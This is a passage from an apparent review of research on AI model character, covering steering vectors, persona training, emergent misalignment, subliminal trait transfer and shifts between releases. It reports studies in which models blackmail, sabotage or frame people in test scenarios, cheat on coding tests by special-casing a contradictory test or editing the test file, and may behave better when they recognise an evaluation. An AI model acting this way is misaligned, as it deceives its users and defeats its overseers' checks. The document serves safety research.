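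*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured 53 traits with and without steering in two finished models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it, and "steerable" if it started lower and rose by at least 10. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models, while exaggeration was among the most steerable. Steering therefore worked best on traits the models did not normally show, partly because high scores have little room to rise.

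Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil answers needed to extract a vector, even when asked to play an evil character, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to as much as 62, which shows that the original model had a usable direction for evil despite its refusals.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the model kept the same internal direction, either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour in a model. An early vector may therefore work on a finished model because it overlaps with a newer direction, or because it affects the same later computations in a different way. The random and shuffled controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance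 would have the same effect, but they don't rule out these two explanations.

This distinction resolves the apparent conflict with the item maps, which Huang and Cai also measured in Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. For example, a model might yield to the user whenever its activation along a sycophancy direction is at least 4. The table gives that activation for three questions.

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
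|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Base model with 3 added | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Finished model | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Finished model with 3 added | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The direction stays the same from the base model to the finished model, and steering along it makes both models yield on every question. Their average positions along the direction are also equal. But without steering, the base model yields only on question A and the finished model only on question C. Post-training can leave a direction intact while changing which prompts move the model along it. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the projection onto the direction for each of Huang and Cai's 240 moral accounts at successive checkpoints.

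According to the textbook, Feng and colleagues found that vectors for different Big Five traits were roughly at right angles to each other. But when Zierahn and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores, four of the five traits merged. Both findings can be true, because a network can represent two traits separately even if developers tend to raise or lower both together.

### The default assistant as a position among characters

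In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where a model's usual character lies among all those it can play, which single traits don't show. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a trickster, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most.

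The main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst. It was much the same in all three models, with the roles' positions correlating above .92 between models. The models' default answers lay 3% of the way in from the analytical end of the range. On the other leading directions, they lay 27% to 50% of the way in from an edge.

Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the difference between the average default activation and the average over roles:

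v_axis = h̄_default − h̄_roles

Pushing models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim a human name or past. Pushing them toward it reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful persona. Position on the axis therefore affects behaviour, but it can't be used to distinguish one assistant's character from another's, because all three models' defaults lie near the same end. The traits closest to each default did differ. Gemma's included calm and methodical, and Llama's included diplomatic and supportive.

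Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predates post-training by adding it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious callings. The axis's link to being an AI seems to have come later. Gemma's main directions were also nearly identical in the base and finished models, but the researchers measured both on text the finished model had written, which may have made them look more alike.

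Conversations can easily move a model from its default position. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Their position depended mainly on the latest user message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request in the next turn (r = .39 to .52).

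Lu and colleagues reduced this by preventing activations from falling below a set point on the axis. That cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of its range of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. Comparing positions between checkpoints therefore requires using the same conversations.

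### Whether post-training selects an existing persona

These findings fit a broader hypothesis that Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe, but don't claim to have originated, in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

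In its strictest form, the hypothesis treats fine-tuning as an update by Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the assistant being malicious and 98% to it being careful. A malicious assistant would insert a security flaw half the time, and a careful one 1% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the probability of malice rises to about 51%. If the user had asked for flawed code, either kind of assistant would have written it, so the probability would have stayed near 2%. This matches experiments in which models trained on insecure code became broadly harmful, but not when the training prompts explicitly requested such code.

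The "toxic persona" direction is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning in four open models strengthened directions for sarcasm and deception and weakened those for the assistant's identity. When they searched a million web documents for text related to the directions that caused the harm, they found recurring stories about villains. This connection doesn't prove that the directions were learned from such stories. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can read emotions from base models' activations as accurately as from finished models'.

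This evidence may be one-sided. Marks and colleagues point out that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, so researchers would find them more often. They also cite work in which small models fine-tuned on chess puzzles appeared to learn new abilities, which is hard to describe as selecting from what the models learned in pretraining.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues also complicates the hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a prompt, written in the user's voice, which said that a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. When heads meant the harmless task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the model's predictions even where the assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues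 consider the strict Bayesian version of the hypothesis too strong and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the selected persona explains.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether training on material about the desired character from the first token could prepare a model to adopt it. At the end of pretraining, the prepared model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary one scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training. Pretraining can therefore influence a finished model's character without much effect on the base model's behaviour, so an early behavioural test would miss most of that influence.

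The hypothesis predicts that the finished model's traits will have recognisable precursors in the base model. It doesn't predict a stable default, because if pretraining supplies many characters, two developers can select different ones from the same base, as the different item maps of sibling models would suggest. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could weaken the link between the base model's traits and the finished model's, although they had not noticed the hypothesis becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

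## What fine-tuning experiments do to an existing character

If post-training selects one character from the many that a base model can produce, further training could select a different one. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a finished assistant on data that show a particular trait and comparing the result with the original. Because they know which trait they tried to teach, they can check whether it lasts and whether it appears in situations the data didn't cover.

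Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone and train a low-rank adapter. For each table of weights W, the adapter learns a correction

ΔW = BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a rank of 64, B and A together contain about 3% as many numbers as W. A correction of this size is enough to give an assistant a very different manner.

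### Training a new default character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave 11 personas to each of three finished assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included humorous, remorseful, sycophantic and malicious assistants. The researchers described each one in a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements and trained it in two stages:

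- **Distillation.** Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The assistant answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the assistant to prefer the other model's answers to its own.
- **Introspection.** The partly trained assistant writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT then trains it on all 12,000.

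To test whether the persona had become the default, the researchers had the original model answer a question as it normally would. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next answer. The original answer stayed in the conversation and pulled the trained model back toward its old character.

A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had written each follow-up. Its F1 score combines precision P, the share of its guesses for a persona that are right, with recall R, the share of that persona's answers it finds:

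F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Random guessing would score about .09.

| F1 on the follow-up answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation only | .79 | .66 | .84 |
| After both stages | .95 | .86 | .95 |

The second stage clearly made the personas harder to dislodge, at least for one turn. But a classifier can recognise a sarcastic assistant from its phrasing alone, so these scores may partly measure style.

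Another of their tests measured which traits a model chooses to show. The prompt named two traits from a list of about 150 and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model inferred the choice from the answer, and 25,000 such choices produced a ranking of the traits. Before training, the three models' rankings correlated at .44 on average. Gemma was unusually excitable, for example, while Qwen was more methodical. Training all three on the "loving" constitution raised the correlation to .87, removing most of the differences between their profiles. However, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular.

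The training also had unintended effects. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both the loving persona and an ethical one called "flourishing". Most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, except with the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice.

Other researchers have since adapted this method to the Big Five, training one adapter to raise each trait and another to lower it. They could adjust and combine the adapters by simple arithmetic:

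W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

Here s₁ and s₂ set the strength of the two adapters. A negative value inverts an adapter, so subtracting the one that raises neuroticism works much like adding the one that lowers it. In Llama 3.1 8B, combining an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion changed each of those traits about as much as its own adapter did alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict, and large values of s damaged the model's abilities.

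These researchers also trained a control adapter, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. The control adapter still changed how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original therefore makes some effects of the training procedure look like effects of the trait. A copy trained in the same way on neutral data is a better comparison.

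### Whether an installed trait lasts

Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote. If each model slightly exaggerated its predecessor's habits, a mild trait could become extreme. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

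The researchers first fine-tuned an assistant on a few examples of the trait. This seed model answered requests for advice, and its answers became the training data for a fresh copy of the original assistant. That copy then wrote the training data for the next fresh copy, and so on. A judge model scored the trait from 1 to 100 in each cycle. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the seed model.

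With SFT, traits mostly persisted or faded. The belief in luck grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples preserved traits better without strengthening them, and one trait lasted at least 20 cycles. When the models wrote documents instead of chat answers, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Models whose traits grew stronger also tended to become incoherent. One scored close to the maximum for believing in luck because it wrote little except lucky emojis.

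Repeated DPO was the exception. Each cycle trained the previous model further, treating that model's answers as better than the original assistant's. Traits often grew until they reached an extreme, and the text usually stayed fairly coherent. When each cycle restarted from the original assistant, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained in one configuration, where it stopped after the second cycle.

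DPO's limit on change helps to explain this. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, but here the reference was the model at the start of each cycle. If the penalty allowed a trait to rise by 5 points per cycle, ten consecutive cycles could raise it by 50, whereas ten runs that each restarted from the original model would raise it by only 5 each. A developer who keeps updating one model on users' preferences is training in consecutive cycles, and Roe and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a trait that users might keep rewarding. Their datasets were small, and they measured each trait with only 12 questions.

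A trait can also pass between models through data that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked this effect across ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl as the model's choice of animal. They then had this model continue lists of random numbers and removed any output containing words. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining numbers, and that copy generated the numbers for training the next one.

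The researchers measured the trait by how often a model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal, and by how far its activations had shifted from the original model's in the direction that owl training had shifted other teachers' activations. The table gives each measure as a share of the teacher's value.

| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 1.00 | .556 | .211 |
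| Movement along the owl direction (layer 24) | 1.00 | about .75 | .575 |

The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so 21% after ten generations is well above its default. Between the first and tenth generations, the mentions fell by about 10% per step on average, but the internal measure fell more slowly. It closely followed

πₖ ∝ k^(−0.11)

where πₖ is its value in generation k. Under this formula, each doubling of the number of generations removes only about 7% of what remains. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish.

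When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's usual system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their activations still pointed in the owl direction on every question. Adding an activation shift from one of these models to the original Qwen could make it mention owls even without the system prompt. As with persona vectors from pretraining, the owl direction remained usable but no longer determined the model's default behaviour.

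The experiment shows that a behavioural test can miss a trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. It doesn't show that most traits survive such a chain. It tested one harmless trait on one base model, and the researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced many usable numbers.

### When a narrow lesson changes the whole character

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can abruptly change a model's character. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a task such as writing insecure code become broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and on risky advice about extreme sports.

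Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that would predict how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five assistants from four families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured the same behaviour in others. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and several other settings, and found that the two rates approximately followed

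Φ⁻¹(p_outside) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_inside)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly behaviour outside the training subject follows behaviour inside it. Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. If 16% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the formula predicts 8% in the other subject. At 50% it predicts 21%, and at 84% it predicts 42%.

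For each of the 14 pairs of subjects plotted in the main results, a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. On the harder test of predicting a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Some exceptions were large. For example, the slope from extreme sports to medicine was only 0.16 for Olmo 3 7B, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

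In these results, unsafe behaviour outside the training subject rises with unsafe behaviour inside it, which makes emergent misalignment look less mysterious. Gentler training is a poor remedy because using a smaller adapter or penalising large weights barely changed the slope of this relationship. These measures reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well. Training only the last three layers did lower the slope, which was 0.37 for medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training subject as inside it, whichever layers the researchers trained.

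A behaviour can also spread from one system prompt to another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two assistants to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, confirming users' wrong answers, reasoning briefly, and cheating on coding tests. They taught each behaviour under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

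Narrowness is high when a behaviour appears only under its training prompt and zero when it appears equally everywhere. Behaviour taught under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour taught under some unusual prompts stayed confined to them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to how much a prompt changes the model's default persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position. Larger shifts correlated with greater narrowness, averaging .72 in Qwen3-4B and .59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

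An intervention supports this explanation. The researchers trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful prompt as it would under no system prompt. When they later taught it to confirm wrong answers, the narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26.0. For cheating on code, the narrowness fell from 18.5 to about zero, but for goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Training the model to match other personas under the playful prompt had a smaller effect in every case. The default persona therefore matters, but something else accounts for most of the narrowness for goblins.

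### Alignment training that carries over

Developers want good behaviour to spread in the same way, but it often doesn't. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of Claude, using fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

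Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Using answers in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers lowered it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma. These achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, even though the assistant never faced the dilemma itself.

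The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have overestimated how much Sonnet 4.5's character had improved.

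The quality of the answers mattered more than their number. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), the misconduct rate was 19%. In separate experiments, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before teaching it to chat. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

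Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic, writing that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found that the most direct ones had the narrow effect Lindsey describes. Their best results show that broad change is possible, but they don't show that it is usual.

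In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer conversations, but they were selected for their results and may not represent a typical attempt.

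How a model generalises from fine-tuning also depends on what it learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values as a result. A developer therefore cannot measure how a fine-tuning dataset affects one model's character and assume it will affect every other model the same way.

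### Differences between random seeds

Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different characters. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds for this reason, but many studies train only one model per condition.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. Scores varied most for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, from .73 to .82 depending on the seed. Part of this range came from randomness in the answers, which the researchers generated at a temperature of 0.7.

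The range of five normally distributed scores averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point range implies a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of √2 × 3.9, or about 5.5 points, and a real effect of 10 points would barely stand out from the variation between seeds. With five seeds in each condition, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points. Most of Fraser and colleagues' models varied less than this one, but a researcher with only one run can't know how much its score depends on the seed.

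Chance has a larger effect on unstable processes. Roe and colleagues chose cases in which a trait had grown over repeated supervised fine-tuning and reran the later cycles ten times with new random seeds. The belief in luck grew again in none of the ten reruns, and sycophancy grew again in five. When they also retrained the seed model, the growth did not return in any rerun.

Models trained to have the same trait can differ in ways that a test of that trait doesn't detect. Vo and colleagues trained eight teacher models to love owls, using the same recipe with different seeds, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. But some had become much worse at following an unrelated instruction. They kept writing words when asked for numbers, so the share of each teacher's number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

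### When a small change leaves character intact

The amount of training data is a poor predictor of how much a model's character will change. Ninety examples were enough to make Qwen name owls every time, while 10,000 examples of good conduct lowered Claude's rate of misconduct by only 7 points. The change depends more on how far the examples differ from what the model would have written anyway.

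Fraser and colleagues tested this with two ordinary instruction datasets with all safety-related questions removed. Training on them made the models more willing to fulfil unsafe requests in every case. The researchers then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written. Training the model on its own answers raised harmfulness far less, and on one dataset lowered it at first, so the act of fine-tuning was not the main cause.

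Fraser and colleagues describe both models in this experiment as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the base versions. If they used the base versions, the models may have become more harmful partly because they were learning to carry out requests of any kind. The result is still consistent with the persona-vector method of forecasting, which also compares training examples with the model's own answers.

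A small change is therefore most likely to leave character intact if the new answers resemble the model's existing ones. A change is easier to contain if the training uses a distinctive system prompt, though Zhao and colleagues' correlations are too weak to guarantee this. The risk is greatest when a developer trains the model under its usual prompt on data that show a new trait, or repeatedly rewards the same tendency without returning to an earlier checkpoint. Sycophancy needs particular care because it spread readily from one subject to another.

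These judgements concern average rates. Huang and Cai found that a model's average can stay the same while the questions it yields on change. Small fine-tuning runs might also cause such changes, but the experiments on repeated training and on spread between subjects report only overall rates and scores. Repeating these experiments while recording which questions the model yields on before and after fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

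## Comparing successive releases of the same model family

Fine-tuning experiments change only one part of a model's training, but a new release can differ from its predecessor in data, training and size all at once. Users still see the same family name and may expect the same character.

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large differences between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had released only months apart. Their study compared two points in time and one company's models. Later studies cover more families and longer series of releases.

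### Cheating in 44 releases

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) uses methods that criminologists developed to study who keeps offending and who stops. The study tested 44 releases from six model families, dating from March 2025 to October 2026. Each release attempted 20 small programming tasks under three conditions, for 60 episodes per release and 2,640 in all.

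In each episode, the model receives a written description of one Python function and five automatic tests. Four tests agree with the description and the fifth contradicts it. For example, one function should recognise palindromes, phrases that read the same in both directions, but the fifth test passes only if the function rejects a famous palindrome. The instructions require all five tests to pass and forbid changing the test file. An honest model writes a correct function, leaves the fifth test failing and tells the user about the contradiction. A cheating model usually adds a special case that gives the wrong answer for that phrase.

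A program counted an episode as cheating if the model changed the test file or if its function passed the fifth test. A researcher who did not know which model had written the code reviewed 100 solutions and classified 97 of them the same way as the program. Lack of skill doesn't explain the cheating, because the functions passed the four valid tests in about 99% of cheating episodes and 98% of honest ones.

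The models cheated in 64% of episodes overall. The table gives the rate for each release in date order, and each family's average before and after the start of July 2026.

| Family | Cheating rate of each release, % | Average before July 2026 | Average since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 77, 52, 55, 73, 70, 80, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 68 | 0 |
| GPT | 85, 100, 100, 87, 100, 97, 57, 0 | 94 | 51 |
| Gemini | 58, 95, 90, 100, 100, 87, 67, 13 | 86 | 67 |
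| Qwen | 43, 40, 47, 68, 17 | 50 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 32, 95, 67, 88, 67, 60, 43 | 70 | 52 |
| Kimi | 90, 87, 78, 83, 95, 90 | 85 | 93 |

All six Kimi releases cheated in 78% to 95% of episodes. Claude's rate fell from 80% in Sonnet 5 to 2% in Opus 5, the next release, and the three releases after that never cheated. GPT's rate fell from 97% to 57% to 0% over three consecutive releases. With 60 episodes, sampling error can explain a difference of several points between neighbouring releases, but not drops this large.

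### Why a release is predictable and its family is not

Ozer and colleagues found that knowing the release explains 44% of the variation in cheating between episodes, while the task and the condition together explain 5%. The 44% follows from the rates in the table. If p is the overall cheating rate, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and the share that the release explains is

variance of the release rates / [p(1 − p)] = .101 / (.644 × .356) ≈ .44

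The three conditions made little difference. The models cheated in 65% of episodes without pressure, 67% when told that their previous three attempts had failed, and 61% when told that failing agents would be shut down. These results suggest that the models' dispositions matter more than their circumstances, although the circumstances hardly varied. Every task was a short Python function with one contradictory test, so the 5% figure is weak evidence of how the same models would behave in other settings, such as a long research project.

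Model family explains about 31% of the variance in rates across the 44 releases. Sorting the releases into six groups at random would explain (6 − 1) / (44 − 1), or about 12%, on average. Random sorting matched or exceeded 31% in only 1.3% of trials.

The result weakened when the researchers left out seven releases whose data they had reused from an experiment a month earlier. Family then explained 25%, compared with about 14% for random groups, and chance could produce a value that high one time in ten. Several of the seven were unusually high or low for their families, and removing them also left fewer releases to compare. The evidence for family resemblance is therefore moderate at best. Each family also comes from a different developer, so any resemblance could be due to the developer's methods as much as to anything inherited from earlier models.

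A release can behave consistently even if its family name predicts little about it. All of a release's episodes come from the same weights, so training's effect on its tendency to cheat is present in every episode. Two releases in a family have different weights, so their tendencies to cheat are linked only if the developer builds one from the other or trains both towards the same behaviour. The ten Claude releases had an average cheating rate of 41%, but none came within 10 points of it.

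Ozer and colleagues tested this by predicting each release's rate from the average of its relatives. These predictions missed by 23.5 points on average, compared with 26.8 for predictions that ignored the family. For the 38 releases with a predecessor in the data, using the predecessor's rate reduced the average miss to 18.3 points, compared with 24.4 for the family average. This advantage would be expected if character changes in occasional jumps. The predecessor's rate missed by 78 points at Claude's drop and by at most 2 afterward, while an average that includes the older models would miss every time. However, the 95% interval for the advantage runs from −0.3 to 12.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

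Even the Kimi releases, which cheated at steady rates, may differ in other behavior. The researchers searched each final report for words such as "contradict" to see whether the model had told the user about the faulty test. They found disclosures in 13% to 20% of episodes for five Kimi releases and in 67% for Kimi K3. In a check sample, the search missed about a quarter of the disclosures, too few to explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 cheated about equally often (73% and 70%), but the search found disclosures in 23% of Sonnet's reports and 77% of Opus's. A developer's customers would probably care about that difference, which the cheating rate alone doesn't show.

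### Whether newer releases cheat less

Within a family, each additional year multiplied the odds of cheating by .29 (95% interval .07 to .72). For example, if a release cheats in 75% of episodes (odds of 3 to 1), the predicted rate for a release one year later is about 47% (odds of .87 to 1).

Cheating fell sharply only in the latest releases, though. The average release cheated in 73% of episodes in the first half of 2025, then 77%, then 74%, and then 45% from July 2026 onwards. Among releases before July 2026, later ones were more likely to cheat. Ozer and colleagues chose July as the dividing line after seeing the data, so the pattern needs confirming with new releases.

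The family averages also allow rough estimates of mean-level and rank-order stability. With each family weighted equally, the mean fell from about 76% to 47%, a drop of 1.8 times the standard deviation between families before July. The families' rank order was only partly preserved, with a rank correlation of about .54. Kimi moved from third to first, GPT from first to fourth, and Claude from fifth to last. With six families, a rank correlation must reach about .89 to be statistically significant, so these data are compatible with anything from no rank-order stability to a great deal of it.

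The families have also become less alike. The standard deviation of their averages rose from 9 points in the first half of 2025 to 31 in the second half of 2026, and five of the 16 newest releases accounted for 64% of the cheating in that group. Among people, offending becomes concentrated in a few individuals partly because most others stop, but each release's weights stay fixed, so the change here came from new models replacing old ones.

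The drop could also be smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment, because newer models may recognise an artificial evaluation and behave better in it. Ozer and colleagues could not rule this out, and their tasks would be fairly easy to recognise, since one of the five tests was obviously wrong.

### How much change to expect without drift

Cheating rates changed a lot, but they are only one measure. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five tests on three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all small open models. Two of the tests covered social stereotypes, and the others covered common falsehoods, toxic statements and which requests to refuse. Each test had 200 questions, which the researchers asked in three prompt formats.

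Four families, five tests and two steps between generations give 40 changes in score. Their average size, ignoring direction, was 8.0 percentage points. Such an average would be above zero even if nothing had changed, because chance errors in either direction count as change. Fan and colleagues estimated how large it would then be:

1. For each family, test and prompt format, they pooled the answers of all three generations to get a single rate of correct answers.
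2. They simulated a score for each generation from that rate, as if the generations were equally good.
3. They calculated the average size of the 40 simulated changes, and repeated the procedure 5,000 times.

The simulated average was 2.2 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.3. A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. For two scores based on n answers each, with a true rate p, the expected size of a chance difference is

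√(2/π) × √2 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p near .5 and n = 600, this is about 2.3 points.

However, the 600 answers come from 200 questions, each asked in three formats. If a model always answered the three formats alike, n would be only 200 and the expected difference would rise to 4.0 points, which is still half the observed difference. Other features of the design lower the expected difference. Every generation answered the same questions, and the models always gave their most probable answer, so retesting identical weights should have produced almost no change. The 2.2 points is therefore the expected difference between different models of equal quality, and Fan and colleagues present the ratio of 3.6 as a measure of size, not a formal significance test.

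Nineteen of the 40 changes (47.5%) were for the worse. Qwen's score on the falsehoods test rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Scores changed almost as much between generations of the same size (7.7 points on average) as between generations of different sizes (8.5 points).

These scores are weaker evidence about character than the cheating rates. Four of the five tests were adapted versions, and a small model may have answered wrongly because it misunderstood the question. The models had at most 12 billion weights, which the researchers compressed to 4 bits each. Still, the results show that a safety score from one release is a poor substitute for testing the next.

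These comparisons can't show whether the families kept their rank order. The best-scoring family changed in nine of ten comparisons, but with four equally matched families, it would change three times in four by chance. Pairs of families swapped places 55% of the time, compared with 50% under random reordering. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, is therefore .45 − .55 = −.10.

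Moderately stable rankings could easily have produced these results. Four families are too few to settle whether rankings last, and pooling the five tests adds little independent information because all five used the same 12 models. Many scores were also too close to rank reliably. On one stereotype test, for example, the second generation's scores ranged only from 49.5% to 58.3%.

### Changes in style

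Style can change as abruptly as cheating. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit since updated with 2026 models, had three families answer 500 real user prompts. A judge model compared each answer with the one from GPT-4o and decided which showed more of each of 40 traits, such as politeness or use of bold text. The score for a trait, called its strength, works out as

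strength = (pairs where the tested model shows more − pairs where GPT-4o shows more) / all pairs

If the judge sees a difference in politeness in 60% of pairs, and finds the tested model more polite in 45% of all pairs and GPT-4o more polite in 15%, the strength is .30. A strength of 0 means neither model shows more of the trait overall.

| | Releases compared | Use of bold and italics | Verbosity | Politeness |
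|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.3 | .69, −.50, −.43 | .23, −.85, −.58 | .18, −.28, −.23 |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5, Opus 4.7 | −.42, .11, .32, .34 | −.26, .09, −.04, .09 | −.22, −.10, −.23, −.15 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | .71, .65, .68 | .74, .38, .59 | .47, −.18, −.07 |

For each model family, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two releases on each of the 40 traits, then averaged these differences. The average was .26 for ChatGPT and .13 for both Claude and Gemini. Neither the timing nor the number of releases explains ChatGPT's higher average, since its releases were closer together and Claude had one more release, which gave more chances for a large difference.

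Four overlapping traits related to length and layout (verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting and bold text) make up about 40% of ChatGPT's total change. Without them, the averages would be roughly .17 for ChatGPT, .12 for Gemini and .09 for Claude, so ChatGPT would still be the least stable of the three, but by a smaller margin. Loi's distinction between verbal habits and character matters here, because a company can halve the length of an assistant's answers without changing how the assistant judges a difficult request.

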